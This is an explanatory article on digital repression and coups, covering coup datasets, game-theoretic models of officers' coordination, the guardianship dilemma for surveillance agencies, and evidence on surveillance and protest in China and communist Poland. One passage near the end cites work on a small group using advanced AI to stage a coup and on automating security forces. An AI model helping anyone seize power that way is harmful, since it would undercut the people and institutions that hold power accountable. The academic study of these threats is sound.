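# Digital repression, coups and elite splits: what the evidence shows

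## What are coups, elite splits and digital repression, and how are they measured?

Digital repression is a state's use of digital tools to censor, monitor, disrupt or deceive in order to keep political control. It includes blocking websites, deleting posts, shutting down the internet during demonstrations and running troll campaigns. The monitoring part, called digital surveillance, ranges from reading social media to putting spyware on a minister's phone and using facial recognition in the street. Democracies use some of these tools, but autocracies use them more, and many researchers now study whether the tools keep autocrats in power.

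An autocrat can lose power to the public or to members of his own regime. He governs through a ruling coalition, the people whose support he needs to stay in office. It includes generals, security chiefs, party bosses and relatives, in proportions that vary by country. An elite split is an open break within this coalition, such as a defection, a mutiny, a factional purge or a rival bid for power. A coup attempt is an illegal, overt attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to remove the sitting executive, whether or not it succeeds. If the security services stop the conspirators before they act overtly, it is a foiled plot, which most coup datasets leave out.

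Rulers take measures to prevent coups, which scholars call coup-proofing. One method is the purge, in which a ruler dismisses, arrests, exiles or kills members of the ruling coalition. Another is counterbalancing, in which the ruler sets up armed forces outside the regular army's command, such as a presidential guard, so that no single commander can take the capital unopposed. Counterbalancing creates a problem known as the guardianship dilemma, because a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Digital surveillance of insiders might be another form of coup-proofing. Testing whether it works requires measures of both coups and surveillance, and both are harder to obtain than the number of published datasets suggests.

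### Protest, collapse, removal and coup

Studies of autocratic survival use at least four different outcomes, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others. Protest is collective public action against the government. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright 2020) uses protest data that include only demonstrations of at least 50 people. Leader removal is the exit of one ruler, by any route. Regime collapse is the end of a whole system of rule, not just the replacement of one leader by another. Researchers identify a coup attempt by who acts and how, whether or not it succeeds.

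On 7 November 1987, Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, ousted Habib Bourguiba, who had been president since the 1950s. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, a study of how autocrats lose office, lists this in its coup appendix as a successful "reshuffling" coup, one that replaces the leader but leaves the regime in place. Frantz and colleagues accordingly treat Tunisia as a single regime from 1956 to 2011, when protesters brought down both Ben Ali and his system. A study of regime collapse would therefore not count the 1987 coup, even though it removed the president.

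The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* counts 78 successful coups in autocracies from 1970 to 2006. Of these, 40 replaced only the leader and 38 ended the regime. A dataset of regime collapses therefore omits about half of the successful coups and all of the failed ones.

The outcomes also differ greatly in how often they occur. In Frantz and colleagues' sample, which covers 2001 to 2017, an autocracy had a 58 percent chance of at least one protest in a given year and a just under 4 percent chance of collapsing. Effects on common events are far easier to detect statistically than effects on rare ones, which partly explains why protest has received so much attention.

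### Four lists of coups

Most quantitative work on coups starts from the list in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). The paper defines a coup attempt as an "illegal and overt" move by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. The target must be the chief executive, so a police revolt over bad rations counts as a mutiny rather than a coup attempt. The perpetrators must belong to the state, which rules out popular uprisings, rebel offensives and foreign invasions, though foreigners may lend support, as the CIA did in Iran in 1953. The act must be illegal, which excludes a general merely advising a prime minister to resign, but it need not involve any deaths. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne themselves call somewhat arbitrary, so the Soviet plotters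 who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 failed.

The word "overt" matters most here because it excludes plots. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets, checked the entries against news archives and discarded more than 800 of them. In 167 of the discarded cases they found no overt move to seize power, and most of these were plots and rumours. In October 2000, for instance, the Haitian government announced that it had foiled a conspiracy and arrested eight senior police officers. Outsiders could not tell whether the officers had meant to act, and a government has reason to invent a plot when it wants a pretext for a crackdown. Excluding plots is sensible for a general list of coups, but it is a problem for studies of surveillance, because successful surveillance would turn coup attempts into foiled plots, which the list omits.

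The *Coup d'État Project*, run by the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, covers a wider range of events. The Cline Center (2022) defines a coup as an organized effort to remove a national government's executive authority suddenly and irregularly, or to displace authority at its highest levels. The perpetrators may be soldiers, rebels, dissidents or the executive himself. The project sorts events into realized coups, attempted coups and conspiracies (foiled plots), and its compilers require at least two sources for each event.

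In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, by contrast, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) include only attempts by officers of the regular armed forces, and they count a coup as successful only if it lasts at least ten days. Their Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset also codes the leader's place in politics. An "elite officer" coup is led by a political insider, such as a defence minister, a chief of staff or a member of a ruling junta. A "combat officer" coup is led by someone outside the political elite, whatever his rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser, a colonel both times, led one of each in Egypt. He was an outsider when he moved against the monarchy in 1952 and a junta member when he marginalized General Naguib in 1954. By this coding, combat officers led 286 of the 477 attempts. Political insiders led the other 191, which are the coups that come closest to an elite split.

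The Colpus dataset from *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) covers coups since the Second World War. It sorts them by type and records who the plotters were, what they wanted and their leaders' relationship to the ruling regime.

| Dataset | Years | Who may carry out a coup | Plots | Attempts or events | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne (2011 version) | 1950–2010 | Soldiers or civilians within the state | Excluded | 457 | 227 |
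| Cline Center (version 2.2.2) | 1945–early 2026 | Soldiers, rebels, dissidents, the executive himself | Included (281) | 1,161 | 472 |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | Officers of the regular armed forces | Excluded | 477 | 229 |

Coup datasets can have similar totals but include different events. The updated Powell and Thyne list has 475 attempts from 1950 to 2017, almost the same number as Coup Agency and Mechanisms, but Albrecht and colleagues left 34 of the list's events out of their dataset and added 37 others.

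The assault on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021 counts as a coup under some definitions but not others. The Cline Center codes it as both a dissident coup and an auto-coup, a bid by a sitting executive to seize or keep power unlawfully. Powell and Thyne exclude auto-coups and action by crowds from outside the state, so it would probably not count under their published rules. It would not count under the rules of Coup Agency and Mechanisms either, because no group of serving officers led it. Both usages have historical precedent. According to the *ISR Conceptualizing Coups Forum*, a scholarly exchange on the concept, "coup" once meant a violent or illegal act by the ruling power, and people began to use it for acts against rulers as well only after the French Revolution.

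### How experts' answers become a score

Researchers measure digital repression by asking experts. They can't count it directly, because governments hide much of it and a tally of blocked pages would mean little without knowing how many pages there were to block. The main source is the Digital Society Project, which uses the survey system of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a large academic effort to measure political institutions. *Measuring online political activity*, the article that introduces the dataset, describes 35 indicators for 202 countries from 2000 to 2021, and the project has updated the dataset annually since.

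V-Dem aims to have at least five experts answer each question for each country-year (one country observed for one year, the usual unit in cross-national studies). The experts are mostly academics and usually nationals or residents of the country. They choose from a short scale with a written description of each step. The raw scale for internet filtering runs from 0 to 4, and lower numbers mean more repression. In 2021, China scored 0.5, which means that the government filters as a regular practice. Russia and India scored near 2, which means that the government removes about half of the critical content.

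Some experts may be less careful or stricter than others. V-Dem adjusts for this with a Bayesian item-response model, which treats the true level of filtering, for example, as unknown and each expert's answer as a noisy measurement of it. The model estimates how reliable each expert is and where that expert draws the line between one step of the scale and the next. Experts also rate short descriptions of imaginary countries and real countries outside their specialty. If two experts read the same description and one rates it a step harsher, the model uses that gap to estimate how they differ as raters. It produces a single estimate for each question, country and year.

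An index then combines several questions. Frantz and colleagues use six: how far the government censors political posts on social media, how comprehensively it monitors political content there, how often it shuts down social media, how often it shuts down the internet, how much it filters websites, and how widely people use platforms that the state controls. They turn the scores so that higher means more repressive, put every item on a common scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and combine the six:

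index = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅ + z₆) / 6

Here each z is one standardized item. Autocracies average 0.79 on the index and democracies −0.51, with North Korea scoring highest. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of items tracks one underlying quantity, is 0.943 out of a possible 1. For six items, that implies an average correlation of about 0.73 between any two. This consistency is good for an index of general digital repression, but it also means that researchers can hardly use the index to separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of censorship.

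A separate four-item index measures whether a government could filter, shut down, secure and regulate its networks if it chose to. This capacity is worth separating from actual repression because a poor government with little technical skill can still cut off internet access.

*Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein 2025) is the most current alternative. Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published it on 14 November 2025, and it covers 2005 to 2024. He applies factor analysis, which extracts the common dimension behind a set of correlated variables, to eight Digital Society Project items. Five of them also appear in the six-item index: social media censorship, social media monitoring, social media shutdowns, internet shutdowns and filtering. The other three cover false information that the government spreads at home, false information that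 political parties spread at home, and arrests for political content online. Only the monitoring item measures surveillance directly. Arrests provide some indirect information about surveillance, but a blogger can also be imprisoned because a neighbour reported them.

Researchers can relate such scores to outcomes in two ways. A pooled estimate compares regimes both over time and with each other, for example China with Mozambique, so other differences between the countries can affect the result. A within-regime estimate compares each regime only with itself at other times, to see whether its risks change when its repression does. Neither is as good as a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to the outcome changes a country's exposure, allowing a comparison close to random assignment.

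### How often insiders bring autocrats down

For most of the post-war period, coups were the most common way for autocracies to end. Frantz and colleagues count 198 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000. Coups ended about a third of them and protest ended 16 percent. Of the regimes that fell between 2001 and 2017, coups ended about 9 percent and protest ended 23 percent, the same share as elections. Frantz and colleagues therefore call protest the primary threat to present-day autocrats.

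The shift is real, but the later figures rest on few cases. The sample has 41 collapses from 2001 to 2017, excluding foreign invasions, so 9 percent is about four regimes and 23 percent is nine or ten. The percentages also describe only how regimes ended, so they leave out failed coups and coups that replaced one general with another. The series stops before the run of military takeovers that began in Mali in August 2020 and continued in Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon.

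Recorded coup attempts have also declined. Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, or about seven and a half a year, with a peak in the mid-1960s. Their updated list had 475 through 2017, so there were fewer than three a year from 2011 to 2017, in a little over 1 percent of country-years. A later tally of the same data, in the online text *coups and regimes*, gives 491 attempts since 1950, which is about 4 percent of more than 12,000 country-years, democracies included. Of those attempts, 245 succeeded, and the success rate has stayed close to one half over time.

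An elite military unit in Madagascar ousted President Andry Rajoelina in October 2025, according to Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa*. It counts 226 coup attempts in Africa since 1950. On 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger that day but had not yet coded its outcome. They also announced larger updates that would lead to substantial revisions.

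The Cline Center has the fullest recent count, with 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. That is 161 more events than in an earlier version that ran through 2023, but the added events did not all occur after 2023. According to the Cline Center's version history, 113 of them came from checking other scholars' lists, including 66 events that Powell and Thyne had considered and discarded. The other 48, which include conspiracies, came from the two annual reviews of potential new events.

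Coups have become rarer but still happen, and the people who carry them out work for the state. The digital indices mainly describe what the state does to everyone else. Their one surveillance question covers political content on social media, where a colonel is unlikely to reveal plans for a coup. A government that put spyware on every general's phone but left its citizens' posts alone would score low on both indices. Frantz and colleagues do discuss the monitoring of insiders, but in their example the Chinese leadership leaves complaints about local corruption online to monitor how local officials perform, not whether they conspire. The Digital Society Project has a question about how far elites use social media to organize offline action, but it measures what elites do online rather than how closely the ruler watches them, and neither index includes it.

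## Why might monitoring insiders make a coup less likely, or more likely?

Whether putting spyware on every general's phone makes a ruler safer depends on how generals decide whether to join a coup, and they decide largely by guessing what the others will do. An officer who backs a coup may end up in the new government if most of his colleagues back it too, but he may be shot if nobody else joins. Singh, a scholar of coups, interviewed officers in Ghana who had taken part in several coups, some with the rebels and some with the government. According to a review of his book in War on the Rocks, most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They took the side that was more likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. Monitoring can change both what an officer stands to lose and what he expects other officers to do.

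### A coup as a coordination problem

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo 2026) adapts a standard economic model to coups and fits it to coup data. In the model, each of a large number of insiders decides alone whether to join a coup. An insider who joins gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails, and one who stays out gets 0. The coup succeeds if the share of insiders who join is at least θ (theta), the strength of the regime. A regime with θ at or below 0 falls even if nobody joins, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everybody does. Between those values, the outcome depends on what insiders expect one another to do.

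If every insider knew the regime's strength, θ, exactly, the model would allow two outcomes for the same regime. Insiders might all join the coup or all stay out, because each would do what he expected the others to do. Economists remove this ambiguity by assuming that each insider sees θ with a small private error, for example because he has his own impression of the army's mood. He then joins if his estimate of the regime's strength is at or below a cutoff, x*.

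Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the error, let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution, and let θ* be the strength of the strongest regime that falls. At θ*, just enough insiders join, so the share whose impressions lie below x* equals θ* itself:

Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*

Now take the insider whose impression is exactly x*. When private information is nearly precise, his impression outweighs whatever he believed before, so he thinks that the true strength lies around x* with the same small error. His estimate of the coup's chance of success is the chance that the regime is no stronger than θ*:

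Φ((θ* − x*)/σ) = 1 − θ*

He is at the cutoff, so joining and staying out must be worth the same to him:

(1 − θ*)b = θ*k, and therefore θ* = b/(b + k)

Regimes weaker than b/(b + k) fall. With b = 3 and k = 1, the threshold is 0.75, and an insider joins if he thinks the coup has at least a 25 percent chance of success. If surveillance raises k to 5, perhaps because phone records identify participants who could once have denied involvement, the threshold falls to 0.375 and an insider joins only if he sees at least a 62.5 percent chance of success. Regimes with strengths between 0.375 and 0.75 would have fallen before but now survive. The model does not determine how many real regimes lie in that range.

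The direction of the model's predicted effect is more trustworthy than its exact figures. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, laboratory tests have given the model only limited support, and simpler rules, in which players think just a few steps ahead, often fit people's behaviour better. The model also predicts that when information is almost precise, either everyone joins a coup or nobody does. It therefore can't explain failed coups, although about half of recorded attempts fail.

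### How monitoring could prevent a coup

Monitoring can stop a plot before anyone acts. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, writes that rulers need credible information about elites' intentions to manage threats from them, but plotters hide their intentions. Digital tools provide more of this information. Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023), in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, describe Russian probes that screen and store internet traffic, and spyware such as Pegasus, which copies the files on a phone and sends them to the surveillance agency. The known Pegasus targets they mention are dissidents, but the spyware would work equally well on a general's phone.

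It is easy to add detection to the model. Let q be the chance that the security service catches the conspiracy before it acts, in which case everyone who joined loses k. The threshold becomes:

θ* = 1 − k/[(b + k)(1 − q)]

With b = 3 and k = 1, a 50 percent chance of detection lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5. A 75 percent chance lowers it to zero, and no insider joins a coup that needs his help. With a heavier penalty, k = 5, a 37.5 percent chance is enough. A service that would catch fewer than half of all plots could therefore deter all of them, provided that penalties were heavy and insiders believed in its abilities. Insiders respond to the chance of detection they perceive, so a service with a fearsome reputation may deter plots even if it is not good at detecting them.

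Heavier penalties may deter less than the basic model implies. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr, who study repression of rebels, point out that when participants want material rewards, repression that reduces their number leaves a larger share of the spoils for those who remain. In a coup, this would make b rise along with k. If k rises from 1 to 5 while b doubles to 6, the threshold falls to 0.55 instead of 0.375. The spoils would have to grow fivefold, to 15, to fully offset the rise in k.

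Monitoring may also affect the chance of a coup without catching or punishing anyone, if it makes insiders afraid to talk to one another. An officer who can't sound out his colleagues has only a vague idea of how strong the regime is. In the model this means a larger σ, which makes a coup less likely if insiders already thought the regime strong and more likely if they thought it weak. One can calculate the effect from Baker and colleagues' equation for imprecise information, keeping b = 3 and k = 1 and setting both σ and the standard deviation of regime strength to 1. If insiders start out believing that the regime's average strength is 2, the threshold drops from 0.75 to about 0.20, because each officer falls back on the belief that a coup is hopeless and assumes that the others do too. If they start out believing that it is 0, the threshold rises to about 0.97.

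Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, models officers who want to join a coup only if others do, and who all know that a regime that has survived past attempts is relatively strong. They may hold back from a coup however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others not to join. Publicising a foiled plot might have a similar effect, though every officer would also learn that some colleagues had been ready to act.

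The most direct model of digital technology in this field also points towards stability. In Dragu and Lupu's *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021), an authoritarian government puts effort into preventive repression, which means monitoring and disrupting opponents before they can organize. An opposition group puts effort into mobilizing. The government falls with this probability:

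[1 − S(r)] × G(p)

In Dragu and Lupu's model, the government's repressive effort affects its chance of stopping an opposition group from organizing. If repression fails, the group's mobilizing effort affects its chance of bringing the government down. Better technology makes both repression and mobilizing easier, so its net effect is not obvious. But a more active opposition gives the government more reason to repress, while heavier repression gives the opposition less reason to mobilize. The government therefore represses more whether technology helps it or its opponents. Dragu and Lupu conclude that innovation raises both the level of preventive repression and the chance that it succeeds.

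These models assume that the government is a single player and that its opponent is a group outside the state with no access to the government's tools. Neither assumption fits a coup well, because the people the ruler fears may include those who run his surveillance system and can choose whom it monitors.

### How monitoring could bring one about

The guardianship dilemma applies to a surveillance agency because the skills and access that let it protect the ruler would also help it remove him. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that scholars have overstated the problem, because a general who seizes power also takes on the ruler's enemies. In their model, this can keep him loyal. Suppose a general has a 75 percent chance of winning a coup, the attempt reduces his payoff by 0.1, ruling is worth 1 to him, and his present position is worth 0.5. If he also has a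 75 percent chance of beating the regime's outside enemies, a coup is worth 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.1, or about 0.46, and loyalty is worth 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38, so he rebels. If the enemies are so strong that he would beat them only one time in three, a coup is worth 0.15 and loyalty about 0.17, so he stays loyal.

A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can choose a mix of pay and military resources that keeps the general loyal. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the dilemma becomes severe only when the guardian knows more about the threat than the ruler does. An intelligence agency generally fits that condition, because its job is to know more about threats than the ruler could find out for himself.

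The agency can exploit this advantage without rebelling. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, notes that soldiers can betray a dictator by staging a coup or by failing to defend him against an uprising. Similarly, an intelligence chief who hears of a plot can keep quiet and wait to see who wins. Hubert and Little study how rulers control such subordinates. Stalin had Yezhov, the head of his secret police, executed, but such measures deprive a ruler of experienced people and discourage others from serving him. Hubert and Little examine a milder method, holding compromising material on the subordinate. But a secret police chief is also well placed to gather such material on everyone else.

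Some rulers choose subordinates who are too incompetent to be dangerous. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators almost always end up in an information vacuum, surrounded by loyal but incompetent people. In their earlier model, which McMahon and Slantchev discuss, a competent adviser is better at judging the strength of the ruler's enemies and so has more opportunity to profit from betrayal. McMahon and Slantchev reply that a ruler does better to hire able officers and give them fewer resources. This makes sense for an army but is hard to apply to a surveillance agency, because its main resource is information and a ruler who restricts that information also learns less himself.

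Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, calculate how much this dependence lowers a ruler's chance of survival. In their model, the ruler spends part of his resources on protection and promises his security agency a share of the rest. The agency can use the protection budget to protect him or divert some of it into what they call "politics", which enlarges its own share at his expense. If the agency were perfectly loyal and needed no reward, the ruler would spend half of his resources on protection and survive with probability 1/2. Because it may divert the money, he must promise it a share at least as large as the fraction he spends on protection. His best choice is then to set both at one third, which gives him a 1/3 probability of survival (proved in the paper's appendix).

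In this model, the agency never seizes power and in equilibrium diverts nothing, but the possibility that it could do so leaves the ruler worse off. The result therefore supports the claim that relying on such an agency has a downside for the ruler, and only indirectly the claim that agencies carry out coups. When the agency can also enrich itself in ways that leave the ruler's share alone, his chance of survival falls as corruption becomes more profitable, from 1/3 to as little as 1/4. Digital surveillance might create such opportunities, since private files on ministers and businessmen can be used for blackmail, but Dragu and Przeworski do not model the technology.

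Monitoring can also frighten loyal insiders into attempting a coup. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader needs a reputation for reliably rewarding his supporters, and that their collective expectations limit what he can do, much as a constitution would. A ruler who can read his supporters' messages can remove them one at a time before they share what they know. That ability alone may make them stop believing his promises.

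Let d be the chance that the ruler will purge an insider who stays out of a coup that fails, and suppose that a purge costs him as much as joining would have. Staying out is no longer safe, so the additional loss from joining shrinks from k to k(1 − d):

θ* = b/(b + k(1 − d))

With b = 3 and k = 5, a 40 percent chance of a purge raises the threshold from 0.375 to 0.5. An 80 percent chance raises it to 0.75, its level before surveillance raised the penalty for failure. False alarms therefore endanger the ruler as well as the people he arrests. An accurate system helps him by reassuring loyal officers, but it also gives a disloyal officer who knows it is accurate a reason to move before he is caught. Capozza's *When Coups Win* likewise describes fence-sitters who act pre-emptively because the losers of a coup face a purge.

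Monitoring can also make a coup more likely when rival factions have their own surveillance tools. If army intelligence, the interior ministry and the presidential guard can all intercept phones, each can search for discontented officers and check whether a possible ally is sincere. That makes it easier to approach allies, which fear of surveillance was supposed to prevent. A faction may also strike first if it sees another preparing to act. But rivals who watch one another can report one another, as rulers hope when they use counterbalancing. Much depends on whether a faction gains more from denouncing its rival to the ruler or from making a deal with it.

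### When the security chief is the plotter

So far everyone has faced the same k. Suppose instead that the security chief controls the monitoring and can delete the evidence against his own officers. They still face k = 1, while everyone else faces k = 5. With b = 3, his officers will join a coup that has a 25 percent chance of success, but the others will join only if the chance is at least 62.5 percent.

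When groups face different risks, each group joins at the threshold in proportion to b divided by b plus its own k, and the threshold is the average of these proportions, weighted by the groups' sizes. If the service makes up a fifth of the insiders, the calculation is:

θ* = (0.2 × 0.75) + (0.8 × 0.375) = 0.45

The regime is more vulnerable than if monitoring covered everyone (a threshold of 0.375), but safer than with no monitoring (0.75). The chief's position improves if his service counts for more. If it makes up half of the total, the threshold is 0.56. If he can also credibly promise to delete the evidence against anyone who joins him, k falls to 1 for all of them and the threshold returns to 0.75, so monitoring no longer protects the ruler. The plot also goes undetected, because the chief is leading it instead of reporting it.

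Even this may understate the security chief's advantage, because the model counts everyone equally. In Capozza's model, the weight that decides a coup comes from arms, command and proximity to power, and extra people add none merely by joining. If the security service carries half of that weight and obeys its chief, he can bring down any regime with θ up to 0.5 without having to coordinate with anyone outside the service. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their systems internally, raises the more extreme possibility that a small group could use highly advanced AI to carry out a coup that would once have required many conspirators.

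### Who holds the tool, and whom it watches

The prediction that monitoring prevents coups is most convincing when the ruler sees the information himself and the security chief is also monitored. Everyone then faces the higher k, and monitoring narrows the gap in knowledge that McMahon and Slantchev describe. But no ruler can read thousands of phones, and whoever sorts the material for him can leave things out. Automation might remove some of those intermediaries. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an essay on the risks of incremental AI development, argues that automating the security apparatus would weaken its ability to overthrow a government or refuse its orders. This would help the ruler only if he controlled the automated system. A security chief who controlled it would need fewer people's cooperation to stage a coup.

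If a single agency controls the monitoring tool, that agency should become more likely to attempt a coup, even if coups by everyone else become rarer. The overall risk then depends on how powerful the agency is and how many other plotters it can protect. If the ruler splits the tool between two agencies, each again risks being caught plotting, as long as they do not collude and the ruler can tell a true report from an attempt to frame a rival.

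Who is monitored matters just as much. A system that watches only the public doesn't change k or a colonel's chance of being detected, so it doesn't directly protect the ruler from him, though it may enlarge the agency that runs it. Insiders can also use the tools to spy on the ruler. A minister who reads the ruler's messages may learn a week early that he will be dismissed, which raises d to nearly 1 for him and gives him a week to act.

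### What each mechanism predicts

Several of these mechanisms could explain a fall in the number of coups, so other outcomes are needed to tell them apart. The success rate is a promising one. Capozza argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the success rate of coups reflects the plotters' own risks and rewards and is a poor guide to the regimes they attack. In the notation used here, an attempt is justified once its chance of success reaches k/(b + k). If b is 3, deterrence that raises k from 1 to 5 would make coups rarer and raise this threshold from 25 to 62.5 percent. Detection would also raise the success rate of attempts that get as far as an overt move, because plotters would need better odds to make up for the risk of discovery. An expected purge would lower the success rate.

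Capozza notes that the actual success rate of coups has stayed near one half while attempts have become much rarer. If he is right about what the rate measures, this pattern counts against deterrence and detection as the main reasons for the long decline in coups. It does not rule out an effect in particular countries.

The table gives the direction in which each mechanism would push the outcomes if nothing else changed.

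| Mechanism | Foiled plots | Overt attempts | Success rate of attempts | Purges | Likely plotters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | More at first, then fewer as insiders give up | Fewer | Higher, unless exposed plotters rush | More, aimed at real plotters | People whom the monitoring misses |
| Deterrence through heavier losses | Fewer | Fewer | Higher | Fewer | People with little left to lose |
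| Fear of talking | Fewer | Fewer if insiders think the regime strong, more if they think it weak | Unclear | Little change | Small groups with existing ties, such as relatives or one unit |
| The monitoring agency gains power | Fewer of its own, because it hides them | More by the agency, fewer by others | Higher for the agency | More, either of security chiefs or by them | Intelligence and security officers |
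| Tools spread among factions | More, including invented ones | More, unless the factions report one another | Unclear | More, along factional lines | Faction leaders with their own monitoring |
| Insiders expect a purge | Fewer, because plotters act quickly | More | Lower | More, before the attempt | People who think they are next |

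## Does digital repression reduce protest and keep autocracies in power?

Autocracies that step up digital repression tend to have fewer protests the following year, though estimates of how many fewer differ several-fold. The evidence that they also last longer is much weaker. Almost all of this research is about ordinary citizens, so it applies to coups only if officers and ministers respond to surveillance as citizens do.

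### Protest across autocracies

The main cross-national estimates come from Frantz and colleagues, who relate protest in 88 autocratic regimes from 2001 to 2017 to each regime's score on their six-item index of digital repression. They use the previous year's score because protest can change the score. In Tunisia, for example, protesters toppled the government in 2011, digital repression then fell sharply, and the experts' rating for that year reflected the drop. A same-year comparison would match mass protest with a low score, as if weak digital control had caused the uprising, when the uprising had brought about the weaker control. The lag does not help if a government foresees unrest and tightens control the year before. Repression would then seem to lead to protest, and the estimate would understate how much protest repression prevents.

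Frantz and colleagues adjust for the state's technical capacity to censor, so that they compare governments with similar means. They also adjust for population, time in power, years since the last protest, the general rise in protest over the period and how much people use domestic online media. They prefer kernel regression, which does not assume a straight-line relationship. They include each regime's averages in the model, so the estimate mainly reflects changes within each regime over time.

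With this method, a one-unit rise in the index lowers the chance of at least one protest in a year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58 percent. One unit is a large change, slightly more than the standard deviation of 0.82. In a separate analysis, the same rise is associated with 6 to 10 percent fewer protests. The effect on whether any protest occurs weakens over the period, while the effect on the number of protests grows. Governments may have become worse at preventing protest altogether and better at limiting the number of protests, but 17 years of data are not enough to be sure.

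Other methods give very different sizes. The appendix to the paper reports these estimates of what a one-unit rise does to the yearly chance of a protest:

| Method | Change in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression with regime averages | −4.8 | 1.6 |
| Pooled linear regression | −13.0 | 2.6 |
| Linear regression with fixed effects for regime and year | −34.6 | 17.0 |

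The last row is the strictest within-regime estimate of the three, because fixed effects remove every stable difference between regimes. It is also the least precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −68 to −1 points. Frantz and colleagues suggest in the appendix that the true effect is roughly 10 to 30 points, if it lies between the estimates from two of their linear approaches. Their main estimate of 4 to 6 points is below that range, perhaps because kernel regression penalises large effects and so pulls estimates towards zero.

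The within-regime estimates are imprecise because they depend on the minority of regimes whose scores moved. Only 18.5 percent of the variation in the index comes from changes within regimes, and many regimes' scores barely moved in the whole period. Still, the negative sign is fairly robust. The estimate stayed negative and significant for each of the five versions of the index that Frantz and colleagues tried. When they added 20 further variables to the fixed-effects model, one at a time, it lost significance only with judicial independence or trade.

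It is also unclear exactly what the index measures. Its correlations with two independent counts of internet shutdowns are only 0.20 and 0.25. Frantz and colleagues explain that these counts include many local shutdowns, as in Kashmir, whereas the experts rate the whole country and probably think mostly of the capital. This is plausible, since protests in the capital threaten a government most, but it means the finding is about repression as experts perceive it.

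Frantz and colleagues illustrate the effect with Cambodia, where the opposition disputed the July 2013 elections and thousands of people protested. The government temporarily blocked Facebook that August and closed internet cafés in one province in December. It set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet in late 2014 and passed a law that gave it more control over telecommunications companies in late 2015. Protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and fell to one in 2017. But the movement had begun to fade by July 2014, before the monitoring team or the law existed, and the government had also used force against the protesters. The case is therefore consistent with the statistical result but doesn't show that digital repression caused the decline in protests.

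### Cameras in China and informers in Poland

Studies within a single country avoid comparing countries as different as Angola and North Korea. In China, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) find in *AI-tocracy* that local unrest leads governments to buy more facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduce later unrest. Their data include 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*.

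If police buy cameras where people protest, a simple comparison will show more unrest in places with more cameras. Beraja and colleagues find a reduction despite this, so the purchasing pattern alone cannot explain their result. It is harder to rule out that unrest flares up, prompts a purchase and then dies down as it would have anyway. The unrest data also come from a database compiled automatically from news reports, so if a local government that buys cameras also gets better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest will fall more than actual unrest.

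Evidence from communist Poland suggests instead that surveillance increased protest, though this evidence is weaker than it first seemed. Hager and Krakowski (2022), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, study the secret police in the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region in the south, using surveillance files from 1945 to 1989. They measure protest by the Solidarity trade union's actions from 1980 to 1986, and sabotage by refusals to do "voluntary" Saturday work from 1975 to 1979. Comparing each municipality with itself over time, they find that one more secret police officer is associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage.

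The secret police may have sent officers where they expected trouble. To account for this, Hager and Krakowski use an instrumental variable, something that changes the amount of surveillance but should affect resistance in no other way. In the regime's early years, the secret police depended on Catholic priests to spy on parishioners and recruit informers. The Church assigned priests to parishes, often to replace one who had retired, so whether a community received a priest whom the secret police could corrupt was arguably a matter of luck. The method fails if these priests influenced protest directly, for example by discouraging parishioners from joining.

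In the original article, this method confirmed both findings. But Hager and Krakowski (2024) published a correction under the same title, because they had included the control variables in only one of the method's two stages. With the controls in both, the estimate for protest falls from 0.154 to 0.038 standard deviations (standard error 0.050) and is no longer significant. Its confidence interval, about −0.06 to 0.14, includes both zero and the original 0.09. The estimate for sabotage grows from −0.128 to −0.171. Hager and Krakowski point out that the corrected analysis covers only about 200 municipalities and that other evidence in the article still links surveillance to protest.

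The Polish evidence is therefore stronger for surveillance reducing quiet, individual resistance. It is uncertain whether surveillance also provoked open protest, but Hager and Krakowski offer two reasons why it might have. It made people angry, and anger was the emotion most closely linked to surveillance in the 62 dissident testimonies they analysed. It also gave people a motive to show publicly where they stood, since anyone might be an informer. One dissident went on a public hunger strike to counter suspicions that he was a spy.

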